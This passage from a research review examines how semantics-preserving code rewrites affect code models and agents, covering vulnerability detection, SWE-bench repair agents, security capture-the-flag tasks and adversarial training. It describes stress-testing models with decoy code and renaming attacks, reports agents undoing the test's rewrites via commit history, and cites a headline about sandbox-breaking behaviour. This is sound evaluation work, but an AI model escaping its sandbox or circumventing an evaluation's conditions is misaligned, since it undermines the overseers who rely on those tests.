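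Explanations had a clearer effect on robustness to rewriting. Seven semantics-preserving transformations lowered F1 by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the models that gave only a verdict, but mostly by about one point or less for those that explained first. The models that explained first were generally less accurate, even though the rewriting test alone would make them seem the better detectors.

Larger fixes were easier to recognise. When Huang and colleagues grouped the pairs by how similar the two versions were, Qwen3-8B's verdict-only F1 rose from 50% for the most similar pairs to 63% for the least similar. However, the correlation across individual pairs was very weak. Smaller edits would also be harder for a human expert to notice.

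### Correct verdicts with the wrong explanation

A correct verdict is of limited use if the explanation points a developer to the wrong line. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a function as vulnerable. It attributed the vulnerability to a `sprintf` call and described a nearby `strncpy` call as good practice, but the flaw was in the `strncpy` call.

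Lu and colleagues tested ten models, from a small Llama to Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 114 publicly reported vulnerabilities and their patches. They supplied the code around each function, including its callers up to three levels away, the functions it calls and the relevant type definitions. Each model answered twice, once with a basic prompt and once with one that named the type of weakness to look for. GPT-5 judged whether each explanation identified the same root cause as a reference that human experts had verified. A manual check of 400 judgements found errors in 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances.

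Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong explanation. The rate was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt gave the type of weakness. Every model explained both members of a pair correctly in fewer than 30% of cases.

Only 52.5% of the 4,560 verdicts were correct, where guessing would give 50%. These models had much of the context that function-level datasets leave out, yet on average they barely distinguished vulnerable code from fixed code, so missing context can't fully explain the failures on patches. The newest of the ten models date from 2025, and none could look up more code or run it, as agents that search whole repositories can.

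Lu and colleagues also tested whether models still explain vulnerabilities correctly after the code is rewritten. Real projects are hard to rewrite safely, so they used 100 small programs from Juliet, a public collection of artificial vulnerabilities. They removed comments and names that gave away the answer, applied 26 kinds of transformation, and left the lines containing the flaw untouched. They scored models with a version of F1 that counts a detected vulnerability only if the explanation is correct.

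| Model | Basic prompt, original | Basic prompt, rewritten | Weakness named, original | Weakness named, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Grok-4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Average of all ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

The average fell by half, or 26.7 points, with the basic prompt and by 14.5 points when the prompt named the weakness. Gemini scored 80.0 on rewritten programs when told the weakness, so it could usually still follow the code. Much of its loss with the basic prompt must have come from failing to pick out the right problem among the added clutter.

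These drops are far larger than the 2.5 points in Risse and Böhme's rewriting test, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Lu and colleagues used F1 instead of accuracy and required a correct explanation as well as a correct verdict. Juliet is also public, so the models may have memorised the original programs in training, which would explain some of the drop.

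## Repair agents in randomly rewritten repositories

Unlike the vulnerability detectors, which had to give a verdict without running any code, a repair agent can search the repository, edit files and run tests. Drăgoi notes in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* that agents may therefore be less sensitive to behaviour-preserving changes than standalone models. Mahmud and colleagues tested this by randomly rewriting whole repositories and comparing how often agents fixed the same issue before and after.

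### Fourteen rewrites, two of them decoys

The transformations work only on Python files.

| Kind | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Conditions and expressions | Swap the branches of an if/else and negate its condition; split `if A and B` into nested ifs; swap the sides of a comparison; swap the operands of a commutative operation; add `not not` to a condition |
| Loops | Rewrite a for loop with an explicit iterator; unroll one iteration of a while loop |
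| Names and strings | Rename a local variable, to a synonym if possible; split a string into two joined pieces |
| Inert code | Wrap a block in a condition that is always true; wrap a block in a try/except that raises every exception again; insert a block that never runs |
| Decoys | Assign a keyword from the issue to a variable that nothing reads; add a do-nothing method with a name from the issue |

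Some of these imitate routine refactoring, while others are there to get in the agent's way. Agents often find the relevant code by searching for words from the issue, so a decoy adds false results and a split string hides a true one. Suppose an issue reports that a program ignores its `max_upload` setting, and the repository contains this invented function:

```python
def read_limit(config):
    if "max_upload" in config and config["max_upload"] > 0:
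        return config["max_upload"]
    return 10
```

After three of the transformations, it might look like this:

```python
def read_limit(config):
    note = "max_upload"
    if "max_" + "upload" in config and 0 < config["max_" + "upload"]:
        return config["max_" + "upload"]
    return 10
```

The function still returns the same values, but a search for `max_upload` now finds only the line that does nothing.

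To create a variant of a repository, the sampler makes four random choices:

1. It draws three of the 14 transformations.
2. For each transformation, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability.
3. In each included file, it rewrites 70% of the places where the transformation applies.
4. For the decoys, it draws up to five keywords that a language model has extracted from the issue.

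The sampler never selects test files, but it always selects the files that the developers changed in their fix. The transformations targeted a median of about 7% of the lines.

The sampler uses the issue text and the location of the fix, but not the agent's output. This makes it harsher than scattering the same edits evenly over the repository, so the results don't estimate the effect of ordinary restyling. An adversarial search would look for the most damaging variant, so the measured drop is a lower bound on the drop that a search over the same variants could cause.

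### One run on each variant

Mahmud and colleagues used 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 26 of the 731 issues in SWE-bench Pro, another repair benchmark. They left the issue text unchanged, whereas *Saving SWE-Bench* (2026) rewrites formal issue reports as the kind of request developers type into a chat assistant.

The study tested two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. mini-SWE-agent gives a single agent only a command line, while OpenCode adds tools for searching and editing and can pass work to subagents. Each scaffold ran with Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, which makes 16 configurations of scaffold, model and benchmark. Each configuration ran 20 times on each original repository and once on each of its 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs.

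The degradation for issue i is

Δ(i) = r₀(i) − rₚ(i)

where r₀ is the resolve rate on the original and rₚ the rate on the variants. An agent that succeeds in 18 of 20 original runs and 15 of 20 variant runs has a degradation of 15 percentage points. A configuration's result is the mean over its issues.

The 20 variant runs could have gone to four variants with five runs each. To see why this would be worse, let p_V be the probability that the agent resolves the issue in variant V. Let s² be the variance of p_V between variants, and let v be the average variance of a single run on a fixed variant, which is the mean of p_V(1 − p_V). Averaging K runs on one variant gives a result with variance s² + v/K, because repetition reduces the agent's randomness but not the luck of drawing an easy or hard variant. With R runs in total there are R/K variants, and averaging over them gives

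Var = (s² + v/K) / (R/K) = (K s² + v) / R

With R runs in total and K runs per variant, the variance of the estimate is (Ks² + v)/R, where s² is the variance between variants and v is the variance between runs on the same variant. This grows with K whenever variants differ in difficulty, so K = 1 is best for a fixed R. For example, if s² = 0.05, v = 0.15 and R = 20, one run per variant gives a variance of 0.20/20 = 0.01 and a standard error of 0.10. Five runs per variant give (0.25 + 0.15)/20 = 0.02 and a standard error of 0.14, and would need 40 runs in total to match the precision of the first design.

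The disadvantage of running each variant only once is that a failure may be bad luck, and s² can't be estimated. The experiment can measure the average harm from rewriting, but not whether it comes from a few very damaging variants or from slight damage in all of them. It therefore can't show how much more harm a search for the most damaging variants would do.

Results for single issues are also very uncertain. If an agent resolves an issue in the original repository 90% of the time, 20 runs there contribute a variance of 0.0045, and the variants contribute another 0.01. The standard error of the degradation is then about 12 points, so only a drop of about 24 points or more could be distinguished from chance. Mahmud and colleagues likewise put the threshold at roughly 25 points.

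### Small drops that vary by configuration

The mean resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and in six the 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero. The table averages the four models' results for each scaffold and benchmark, and also shows the model with the largest drop.

| Scaffold and benchmark | Resolve rate, original | Mean drop, in points | Largest drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
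| mini-SWE-agent, Verified | 89.05% | 1.34 | MiniMax, 2.7 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 81.20% | 1.88 | Qwen, 5.5 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Pro | 76.35% | 1.88 | Opus, 6.7 |
| OpenCode, Pro | 79.33% | 3.65 | Kimi, 4.2 |

A different model lost the most in each row. On Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent, the least of the four models, but 5.5 with OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues call this pattern a "jagged" frontier and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and workload, not of the model alone. However, the rewriting hardly changed the ranking of models by resolve rate.

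There is good evidence that rewriting does some harm on average. Six of the 16 configurations showed a significant drop, and if rewriting had no effect, chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one. The resolve rate also fell in 144 of the 432 combinations of issue and configuration and rose in 79, whereas rises and falls should be about equally common if there were no effect. With 16 comparisons, though, one or two of the six significant drops could still be due to chance.

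The changes in ranking are less certain. Most of the drops are too small to distinguish from zero, so the ranking would shift somewhat even if all the models were equally robust. Some rankings also depend on a single issue. With OpenCode, MiniMax resolved one issue from the plotting library seaborn 55 points more often after rewriting, the largest change in either direction that Mahmud and colleagues report. Excluding that issue raises MiniMax's mean drop from 0.5 to about 2.6 points, almost the same as its 2.7 with mini-SWE-agent. Qwen with mini-SWE-agent gained 35 points on the same issue, and excluding it would make Qwen's mean drop about 1.5 points. That is still well below Qwen's 5.5 with OpenCode, so Qwen is the better example of a model whose robustness depends on the scaffold.

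Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that the simpler scaffold is consistently more robust. On Verified, the two averages differ by only half a point. The evidence from Pro is stronger, though Opus is an exception. Judging from the averages in the table, the other three models lost about 0.3 points on average with mini-SWE-agent, while every model lost about two points or more with OpenCode. The experiment compared only two scaffolds, which differ in many ways, so it can't show that simplicity is the reason.

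### The issues behind the largest drop

Three of the 26 Pro issues account for roughly two-thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop in resolve rate. The rate fell by 50, 40 and 35 points on those three issues, and by an average of a little over two points on the other 23.

The 50-point loss was on an issue from Element Web, which is mainly written in TypeScript. The transformations rewrite only Python, so they can't have changed most of its code, and it is hard to see how they could have had such a large effect. Chance may have contributed, because the most extreme of hundreds of results is likely to be partly luck. The other two issues are from Open Library, which is largely written in Python, so the rewriting is a more plausible cause there.

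The confidence intervals cover only the variation between runs on the same issues, so they don't show how much the result would change with different issues. If the 26 Pro issues are a sample from a larger population, the differences between them give Opus's mean drop a standard error of at least about 2.5 points. The true mean drop could then be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points.

The issues aren't a random sample, because Mahmud and colleagues chose ones that Opus had already solved. This was sensible, since an agent that never fixes an issue can't get worse at it, but it means the average drop over the full benchmarks would probably be smaller. All four models are also older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

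### Extra cost and failed searches

Rewriting the repositories raised costs more consistently than it lowered resolve rates. Among successful runs on Verified, the average cost rose in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE-agent. Long failed runs can't explain these increases, because the averages include only successful runs.

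The number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%, so much of the extra cost came from using more tokens per step. Part of this is unavoidable because inserted code makes files longer, and longer files cost more to read even if the agent understands them perfectly. Opus with mini-SWE-agent took about 20% fewer steps on the rewritten Verified repositories but more than doubled its output per step, so its costs still rose by 4.0%.

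Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs in detail to find out what went wrong. They chose most of them for unusual features, such as a large drop or signs that the rewrites had interfered, so the runs illustrate possible failures but don't show how common each one is.

- Opus searched Open Library for a keyword from the issue, and the results were full of decoy strings.
- Kimi saw a test fail in pytest and blamed a split string in a log message. It decided that its own patch was not at fault and submitted the patch, which was wrong.
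- Opus simplified rewritten code in the browser qutebrowser while fixing the issue. The larger patch had more opportunities to break something.
- MiniMax avoided qutebrowser's rewritten core files and looked for the information elsewhere, which took longer.

In these runs, the agents had more trouble finding code and interpreting test results than working out what a single rewritten line did. In CodeCrash, by contrast, the model was given the whole function and only had to predict its output.

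Other agents removed the rewrites. In one run on qutebrowser, MiniMax checked the commit history, saw that the latest commit had added the odd code, and restored the earlier version. Mahmud and colleagues had seen agents do this often when a repository contained many decoys, so they limited how many files the decoys could reach. When an agent undoes the rewrites, the run still counts as a run on a variant even though the agent worked on the original code, so the measured drop in performance is too small. A real project with awkward code would usually have no clean version one commit earlier. Other rewrites can also be harder to spot. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that agents were much worse at identifying and removing transformations taken from real repositories than fixed ones such as loop unrolling.

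Some failures had little to do with the rewriting. One issue from the forum software NodeBB required a change that would break a unit test but prohibited altering any unit tests. Qwen, Kimi and Opus all tried repeatedly to reconcile the two requirements without making progress. A successful run made the required change and left the test failing.

### Security exercises with more rewriting

Each variant in this experiment used only three kinds of transformation. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) applied heavier rewriting to security exercises in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a program to recover a secret text called a flag. They made 24 versions of each of 16 small Python exercises and tested 13 model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, five times on each version. They chose exercises that earlier models solved reliably,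 so the success rate on the original exercises is high by design.

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| Rename all variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Insert comments | 97.0% |
| Insert conditionals that never run and redundant try/except blocks | 95.1% |
| Insert unused functions | 94.3% |
| Insert loops that never run | 88.5% |
| Insert all four kinds | 64.0% |
| Rename, then insert all four kinds | 55.7% |
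| Apply an obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

Renaming hardly affected these agents, although it changed most of code2vec's predictions. The renaming here was random, not adversarial, and the agents could run the program to see what it did. Inserted comments also did little harm, but they were generic or meaningless, whereas the false comments in CodeCrash contradicted the code.

The four kinds of insertion did much more damage together than their separate effects would predict. The combined success rate was 64%, but it would have been about 82% if each kind had independently removed the same share of successes as it did alone. Honarvar and colleagues limited the insertions to keep the combined version about as long as the others, so code length doesn't explain the difference. The results of an experiment with three transformations per variant may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of ten.

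The obfuscation tool renames identifiers, encrypts strings and compresses the program, so an agent has to unpack the code before it can read it. Even the 28.4% success rate overstates how well the agents handle obfuscated code, because in three of the exercises they can get the flag just by running the supplied script, obfuscated or not. If the agents always solved those three, their success rate on the other 13 was only about 12%.

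Almost all failures (97.9%) occurred because the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% because it submitted wrong flags. The agents made nearly twice as many tool calls when all four kinds of insertion were present, many of them to search for and extract the relevant lines. The drop therefore mainly measures the extra work under a fixed token limit. A higher limit might recover some of the losses, but Honarvar and colleagues did not test one.

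### When the workspace changes during the task

All these rewrites were in place before the agent started, and none changed its task. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the task or its environment while the agent was working. For example, another developer might edit the same code, or the user might revise the goal. Such changes may alter the correct answer, as when a library update replaces an interface, so an agent that carries on as before can be wrong.

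*SWE-Shift* has 120 scenarios covering 12 kinds of change. The agent works normally up to a chosen point, where the benchmark saves the agent's history and files. The agent then continues twice from that saved state, once without a change and once with one. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of the continuations without a change and 24.79% of those with one. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.01% to 18.33%, and the other 15 systems also did worse after a change.

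These drops are far larger than those in the rewritten repositories, but they come from a different task, in which the agent has to notice a change, adapt to it and preserve any work that is still valid. The scoring includes extra checks for this. In one scenario, a colleague added an interface to the web framework Django. GPT-5.6 Sol used it, then deleted it while fixing the original issue. All 39 original tests passed, but the run counted as a failure because the colleague's interface was gone.

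Some of the checks concern procedure. In a scikit-learn scenario, the agent passed the original task checks but failed partly because it had not consulted a source of evidence again after its final edits. None of the 17 systems ever succeeded in both continuations when the change made earlier evidence out of date, or when it affected the agent's tools or session. Huang and colleagues had confirmed that each scenario had a valid solution using the agent's own tools, but the zero scores may partly reflect how strict the checks are.

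Of the bugs Astra fixed in the original repositories, it fixed only 30% in the rewritten versions. That figure overstates the effect of the rewriting, because some second attempts would have failed by chance even without it. The difference between the average success rates on the original and rewritten versions is more reliable, because chance affects both averages equally.

Huang and colleagues raised the token limit for five of the systems from 4 million to 16 million per continuation, which added less than 0.3 percentage points to the share of cases in which both continuations succeeded. Telling the agent about the change, showing it the current state and deleting the earlier conversation together added 6 to 9 points. Deleting the conversation helped the most in four of the five systems, which suggests that outdated information in the agent's history caused some of the failures.

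## Developers' refactorings compared with synthetic rewrites

The repair agents lost only a few points on average when researchers rewrote their repositories at random. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured much larger losses for agents searching for known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. Some of the code had been rewritten with edits that developers often make, and some with standard transformations from earlier robustness studies.

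### The same flaw in neighbouring commits

A vulnerability can stay in a project for many commits before anyone fixes it. Developers keep changing the code in the meantime, so the project's history may contain several versions with the same functionality and the same flaw. Zhu and colleagues found that agents' results differed greatly between such versions, across several kinds of software and vulnerability.

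Developers' refactorings are a natural distribution shift, because nobody made them to test a model. The shift is also unusually controlled, because neighbouring commits share most of their names, libraries, style and purpose.

But agents can get different results even on identical code. If an agent that succeeds half the time runs three times on each of two identical copies, the numbers of successes will differ by two or more about 22% of the time. Comparing enough commits will therefore turn up some large differences that are due to chance. A commit can also change several things at once, so even a real difference doesn't show which change caused it. To separate the causes, Zhu and colleagues applied one kind of edit at a time.

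### From commits to 21 edits

They started with a dataset of more than 700,000 commits. A language model read changes to single C or C++ files and gave each up to three labels describing what the developer had done. The labels had to be general enough to apply to any project, and clear enough for a programmer to picture the change without seeing the code. The model skipped typo fixes, whitespace changes, reworded comments, plain renaming and new tests. This produced a list of 48 recurring edits, and the experiments used 21 of them.

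| Family | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 11 | Move shared code into a helper function; replace branches with a lookup table; remove dead code |
| Robustness | 6 | Check a function's return value; replace a fixed-size buffer with a container; lock shared data |
| Performance | 4 | Move a calculation out of a loop when its result never changes; run a loop in parallel |

A language model applied each edit to whole repositories without tailoring it to the vulnerability. Many of the changes were large. Renaming things but keeping the old names as aliases changed a median of 7,215 lines in about 100 files, while the smallest edit changed 154 lines. Zhu and colleagues also restored the files' modification times so an agent couldn't use them to see what had changed.

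The tasks came from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it. The agent receives a repository and has to produce an input that crashes the program. Zhu and colleagues used the benchmark's hardest setting, with a default budget of $2 per run.

To check equivalence, they ran the benchmark's reference tests and confirmed that the known crashing input still caused a crash. Without the second check, an edit could have accidentally fixed the flaw and made the task impossible. Neither check covers behaviour that the tests don't exercise. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) gives an example from researchers at Northwestern University, in which two patches for a PHP bug both pass the project's existing tests. One fixes the logic, while the other throws an error whenever the inputs look unusual, which breaks calls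 that PHP is supposed to handle.

### Success before and after the edits

The table shows how often each combination of model and scaffold found a crashing input, first in the original repositories and then on average over the 21 edits.

| Model and scaffold | Original | Mean after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.7% | 17.6% |
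| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Average | 32.8% | 20.4% |

The agents lost about 38% of their successes on average. All 21 edits lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate, to between 25.0% and 55.6%. The ranking of the six combinations stayed the same, as it mostly did for repair agents.

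The number of changed lines poorly predicted how much an edit lowered success rates. Replacing raw pointers with objects that free their memory automatically changed a median of only 368 lines, but it lowered success rates the most, by an average of 62.7% relative to the original.

Combining edits lowered the success rate more than applying one. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 33% to 37% when each of three edits was applied alone, and 20.0% when all three were applied together. Honarvar and colleagues found a similar cumulative effect in their security exercises.

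These six combinations don't include the strongest models. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but the low success rates in the table are clearly not the best that current models can achieve. Zhu and colleagues name Mythos 5.2 in their abstract as an agent that a single edit can confuse, but their comparison of all 21 edits doesn't include it.

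### How many tasks the rates cover

The paper describes a representative selection of 186 CyberGym tasks, one per project, but its table of edit sizes covers only 17 or 18 rewritten codebases per edit, and the success rates suggest even fewer. For 16 of the 21 edits, every published rate is a multiple of 1/30, which would fit ten tasks with three runs each. The rates for the other five edits fit six to nine tasks. The rates for the synthetic rewrites are multiples of 1/60, so they seem to come from twice as many runs. These counts are inferred from rounded percentages, but the pattern is very regular.

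With ten tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average loss of 26.5 percentage points amounts to between two and three tasks. The standard error of its original 63.3% would be about 9 points if all 30 runs were independent, but runs on the same task are not. If the agent either always or never solved a given task, the standard error would be about 15 points. Comparing the same tasks before and after an edit removes some of this uncertainty, but the size of the loss on other tasks is still unclear.

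Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment up to nine times per task, using the two most damaging edits from each family. The gap between the original and edited code ranged from 32.8 to 34.8 points, so luck in individual runs can't explain the loss. Repetition doesn't reduce the error that comes from the small number of tasks.

Where an edit raised the success rate, the number of successes rose little or not at all. Locking shared data raised Sonnet 5's rate from 16.7% to 26.7%, or from five successes to eight in 30 runs. The same edit raised Opus 5's rate from 26.7% to 30.0%, which is one extra success. GLM-5.3's rate rose from 10.0% to 16.7% when classes became plain data structures, but these rates fit three successes in 30 runs and three in 18, which would mean that only the number of runs changed. These results give little reason to think that any of these edits makes vulnerabilities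 easier to find.

The same mismatch affects some of the drops. The success rates for the pointer edit are consistent with only eight tasks, while the original rates appear to cover all ten. If the two missing tasks were easy, the 62.7% drop for that edit is too large.

### Averages and worst cases

Zhu and colleagues compared their edits with six synthetic rewrites, using GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex.

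| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Reformat the code | 66.7% |
| Replace if/else with switch | 65.0% |
| Remove comments | 58.3% |
| Insert dead code | 53.3% |
| Turn loops into recursive functions | 31.6% |
| Rename identifiers | 23.3% |
| Average of the six | 49.7% |
| Average of the 21 mined edits | 36.8% |

On average, the developers' edits lower performance by 26.5 points, about twice the 13.6 points for the synthetic rewrites. But three of the six synthetic rewrites had little or no effect. Without them, the synthetic average would be 36.1%, almost the same as for the developers' edits. Dropping the weak rewrites from only one list would be unfair, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on which six rewrites were included. A study with more kinds of renaming and fewer kinds of reformatting could have found the opposite.

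The order also reverses if one compares the most damaging change of each kind. Renaming reduced success to 23.3%, while the worst of the developers' mined edits reduced it to 25.0%. That difference is far too small to matter with so few runs, so an attacker who could make only one change to hide a vulnerability from this agent would have no clear reason to prefer the developers' edits.

The table better supports a difference in consistency. Every mined edit lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success by at least seven points, whereas half of the synthetic rewrites barely changed it. A mined edit chosen at random would therefore lower success more than a synthetic rewrite chosen the same way.

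Developers' refactorings left a lower success rate than similar synthetic changes in two of three comparisons. Replacing branches with a lookup table, a mined edit, left a success rate of 40.0%, against 65.0% for the synthetic switch statements. Removing dead code, also a mined edit, left 43.3%, against 53.3% for the synthetic insertion of dead code. Renaming showed the opposite pattern, with 36.7% for the developers' form, which keeps the old names as aliases, and 23.3% for the synthetic form.

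Renaming lowered performance far more here than in Honarvar and colleagues' security exercises, where the drop was less than one point. Those exercises were small Python programs that the agents solved almost every time. The new names may also have been of a different kind, since Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect of renaming to confusing variable names.

### Undoing the rewrite

An attacker who suspects that code has been rewritten could try to clean it up before looking for vulnerabilities. To test this, Zhu and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the repository before searching it, with a rewriting budget several times larger than the search budget. They either told the model nothing about the original transformation, warned it that the code had been transformed, or named the exact transformation.

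When the agent knew the transformation, it regained 25.9 points on synthetic rewrites and 3.5 on mined edits. The first figure presumably covers only renaming and recursion, the two synthetic rewrites that sharply lowered its success rate. It can't be an average over all six, because adding it to 49.7% would give 75.6%, well above the success rate on the original code. Renaming and recursion had lowered the success rate by about 36 points on average, so the agent recovered roughly 70% of the loss. The six mined edits in this part of the study had lowered it by about 34 points, and the agent recovered about a tenth of that.

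This comparison is better evidence for a real difference than the averages are, because the changes it compares had done similar amounts of damage. Zhu and colleagues think the mined edits are harder to detect and reverse. Detection can't be the whole problem, since the agent did badly even when told which edit to look for. Renaming may be easier to repair, because an agent can work out what a variable does and give it a sensible name without needing the original one, but there is no equally simple way to turn asynchronous code back into the version it came from.

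Zhu and colleagues propose such edits as a defence to slow down attackers' agents and give maintainers time to fix their code. For open-source software, this only helps if attackers can't get a version from before the edit out of the project's history and run their agents on that. The defence would also hinder maintainers who use similar agents to find their own bugs.

### Does the edited code only cost more to read?

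In the security exercises, almost all failures came from agents running out of tokens. Zhu and colleagues examined 109 failed runs on six tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved in the original code but mostly failed after an edit. The model ran out of budget in only 20% of them. In the other 80%, it stopped after producing an input that didn't trigger a vulnerability, even though the prompt included instructions for testing the input and for stopping only after a crash. Failed runs also averaged fewer output tokens than successful ones, 7,091 compared with 8,685, though the second figure comes from just six runs.

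A larger budget still recovered about a third of the points lost on edited code, though Zhu and colleagues call the improvement slight. Success on edited code rose from about 30% at $2 per run to about 42% at $4, then stopped improving, while success on the original code levelled off at $2. The remaining gap of more than 20 points must have some other cause.

More reasoning didn't close the gap either. The agent's success rate on the original code rose from 20.0% with no reasoning to 63.3% at high effort, but on edited code it never exceeded 33.2% at any reasoning level with the $2 budget.

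### Familiar code and safer code

Part of the drop may come from familiarity with the original code. The repositories and their vulnerabilities are public, so a model may have seen the flawed code, the bug report or the fix in training. Restructuring the code could make it harder to recognise, whereas reformatting, which had no measurable effect, leaves nearly all of the tokens in place. Vulnerabilities reported after a model's training cutoff would provide a cleaner test, just as dates help to detect contamination in contest benchmarks.

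This explanation fits what happened when Zhu and colleagues applied the opposite of four of the edits to the original repositories, for example by replacing calls to a helper function with the function's code. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on four tasks, for which its rate on the original code was 50.0%.

| Edit | Success after the edit | Success after its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Move shared code into a helper | 41.7% | 8.3% |
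| Replace nested branches with early exits | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Add branches for platforms or versions | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Move unchanging calculations out of loops | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Rewriting early exits as nested branches hurt the agent in all four cases, and so did the reverse. If one style were easier to follow, one direction should have helped. The rates appear to come from only 12 runs each, so the individual comparisons are weak, but all eight are below those for the original code. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the edit itself matters more than its direction. The results would look much the same if the original code were familiar from training and any substantial change to it did harm.

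A language model applied the edits in both directions, and its changes may have shared some other feature that made the code harder to analyse, such as extra layers of code or an unusual style. Having the same model make changes of similar size that follow none of the 21 patterns would show how much of the damage comes from the patterns.

A simpler possible explanation for some edits is that they made the code safer. Replacing a fixed-size buffer with a container that grows can prevent overlong inputs from causing an overflow. The known crashing input must still crash the program after the edit, but other inputs that crashed the original might not. An agent that needs only one crash would then have fewer to find, and its lower success rate would reflect a harder task. The pointer edit and this buffer edit had the largest average effects, and both replace code prone to memory errors. Safer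 code can't explain every result, because the third largest drop came from moving code into an abstract base class, which has no obvious effect on safety.

### Are edits mined from commits natural?

Other papers use the word "natural" differently. *NatGVD* (2025), an attack on vulnerability detectors, uses it for rule-based rewrites such as negating conditions and converting while loops to for loops, because people and program analysis tools shouldn't easily recognise adversarial code. Zhu and colleagues would count these rewrites as synthetic, since their distinction depends on where the type of edit comes from. In the dispute over variable names, naturalness was also about how code looks to a reader.

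Edits mined from commits only partly meet the definition of natural distribution shift used for the other cases. Developers make these types of changes, but they choose where a change is worthwhile, and the commits that supplied the patterns each changed a single file. The model applied the patterns much more widely. For instance, replacing nested branches with early exits changed a median of 2,223 lines in 61 files, which few developers would do at once. The edited repositories are a stress test that uses ordinary types of changes, so a fall in an agent's success rate from 63.3% to 36.8% doesn't estimate how much that rate would vary during a project's normal development.

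The neighbouring commits bear more directly on that question, because developers wrote every version. A stronger study would collect many commits in which developers refactored vulnerable code without fixing the flaw, and run agents several times on the code before and after each commit. Choosing the commits without looking at any agent's results would avoid favouring versions that happen to be easy for an agent. The paper appeared in October 2026 and seems to have no independent replication or published reply yet.

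## Training against one kind of change and testing on another

A team that trains a model to resist misleading variable names might hope that it will also do better on code from unfamiliar projects. Three different claims could lie behind that hope, and each needs its own evidence:

- Correlation: models that resist attacks well also do well under natural distribution shift.
- Transfer: training a model against one kind of change makes it more robust to the other.
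- Common cause: the same weakness, such as relying on variable names, produces both kinds of failure.

Scores on adversarial inputs and on unfamiliar code can correlate just because some models are better overall. If so, training against attacks might not improve performance on unfamiliar code. Training can also improve both scores for unrelated reasons, for example by giving the model more data.

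Training against one synthetic change does not reliably help even against other synthetic changes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that adversarial training against one change also helped against five, but Risse and Böhme found that vulnerability detectors gained nothing when the training and test rewrites differed.

### GenCode's training loop

Dong and colleagues give the same models two kinds of robustness test, which few studies of code models do. In every epoch (one pass of training), their method GenCode takes four steps:

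1. It applies 23 kinds of change to the training programs. Eighteen are refactorings, such as renaming a local variable or adding a dead branch. The other five treat code as plain text, for example by deleting random words, and can leave a program that doesn't compile.
2. It computes the current model's loss on every altered program.
3. It sorts the altered programs by loss and keeps the worst ones, as many as there were programs in the original training set.
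4. It trains the model on these, using the original labels.

One of the datasets has 48,000 training programs, so the first step produces about 1.1 million candidates, of which GenCode keeps about 4%. Adversarial training usually takes the worst version of each program, but GenCode takes the worst candidates from the whole pool, so it can select many versions of a hard program and none of an easy one.

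Some labels may be wrong after the code is changed. In the bug-detection task, swapping two statements can put a bug into a program labelled "correct". Choosing high-loss examples should favour such mislabelled programs, although GenCode still had the highest accuracy on this task.

Dong and colleagues used GenCode to train CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on four tasks: identifying a program's author, detecting bugs, recognising which problem a program solves, and detecting clones. They tested adversarial robustness with the renaming attacks MHM and ALERT. To test what they call natural robustness, they applied one randomly chosen refactoring to each test program, which is random rewriting rather than natural distribution shift. They chose from 18 refactorings, apparently the same ones that GenCode trains with. They left a refactoring-only baseline out of this comparison to keep it fair,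 but GenCode has much the same advantage.

### Do the two tests rank training methods alike?

GenCode lowered the attack success rate by an average of 8.42 percentage points compared with no augmentation and 4.90 points compared with MixCode. MixCode blends the internal representations of two programs, one of them refactored, and blends their labels in the same proportion. It needs one class label per program, so it can't handle clone detection, which compares pairs of programs. The 4.90-point average therefore covers only three of the four tasks in the 8.42-point average.

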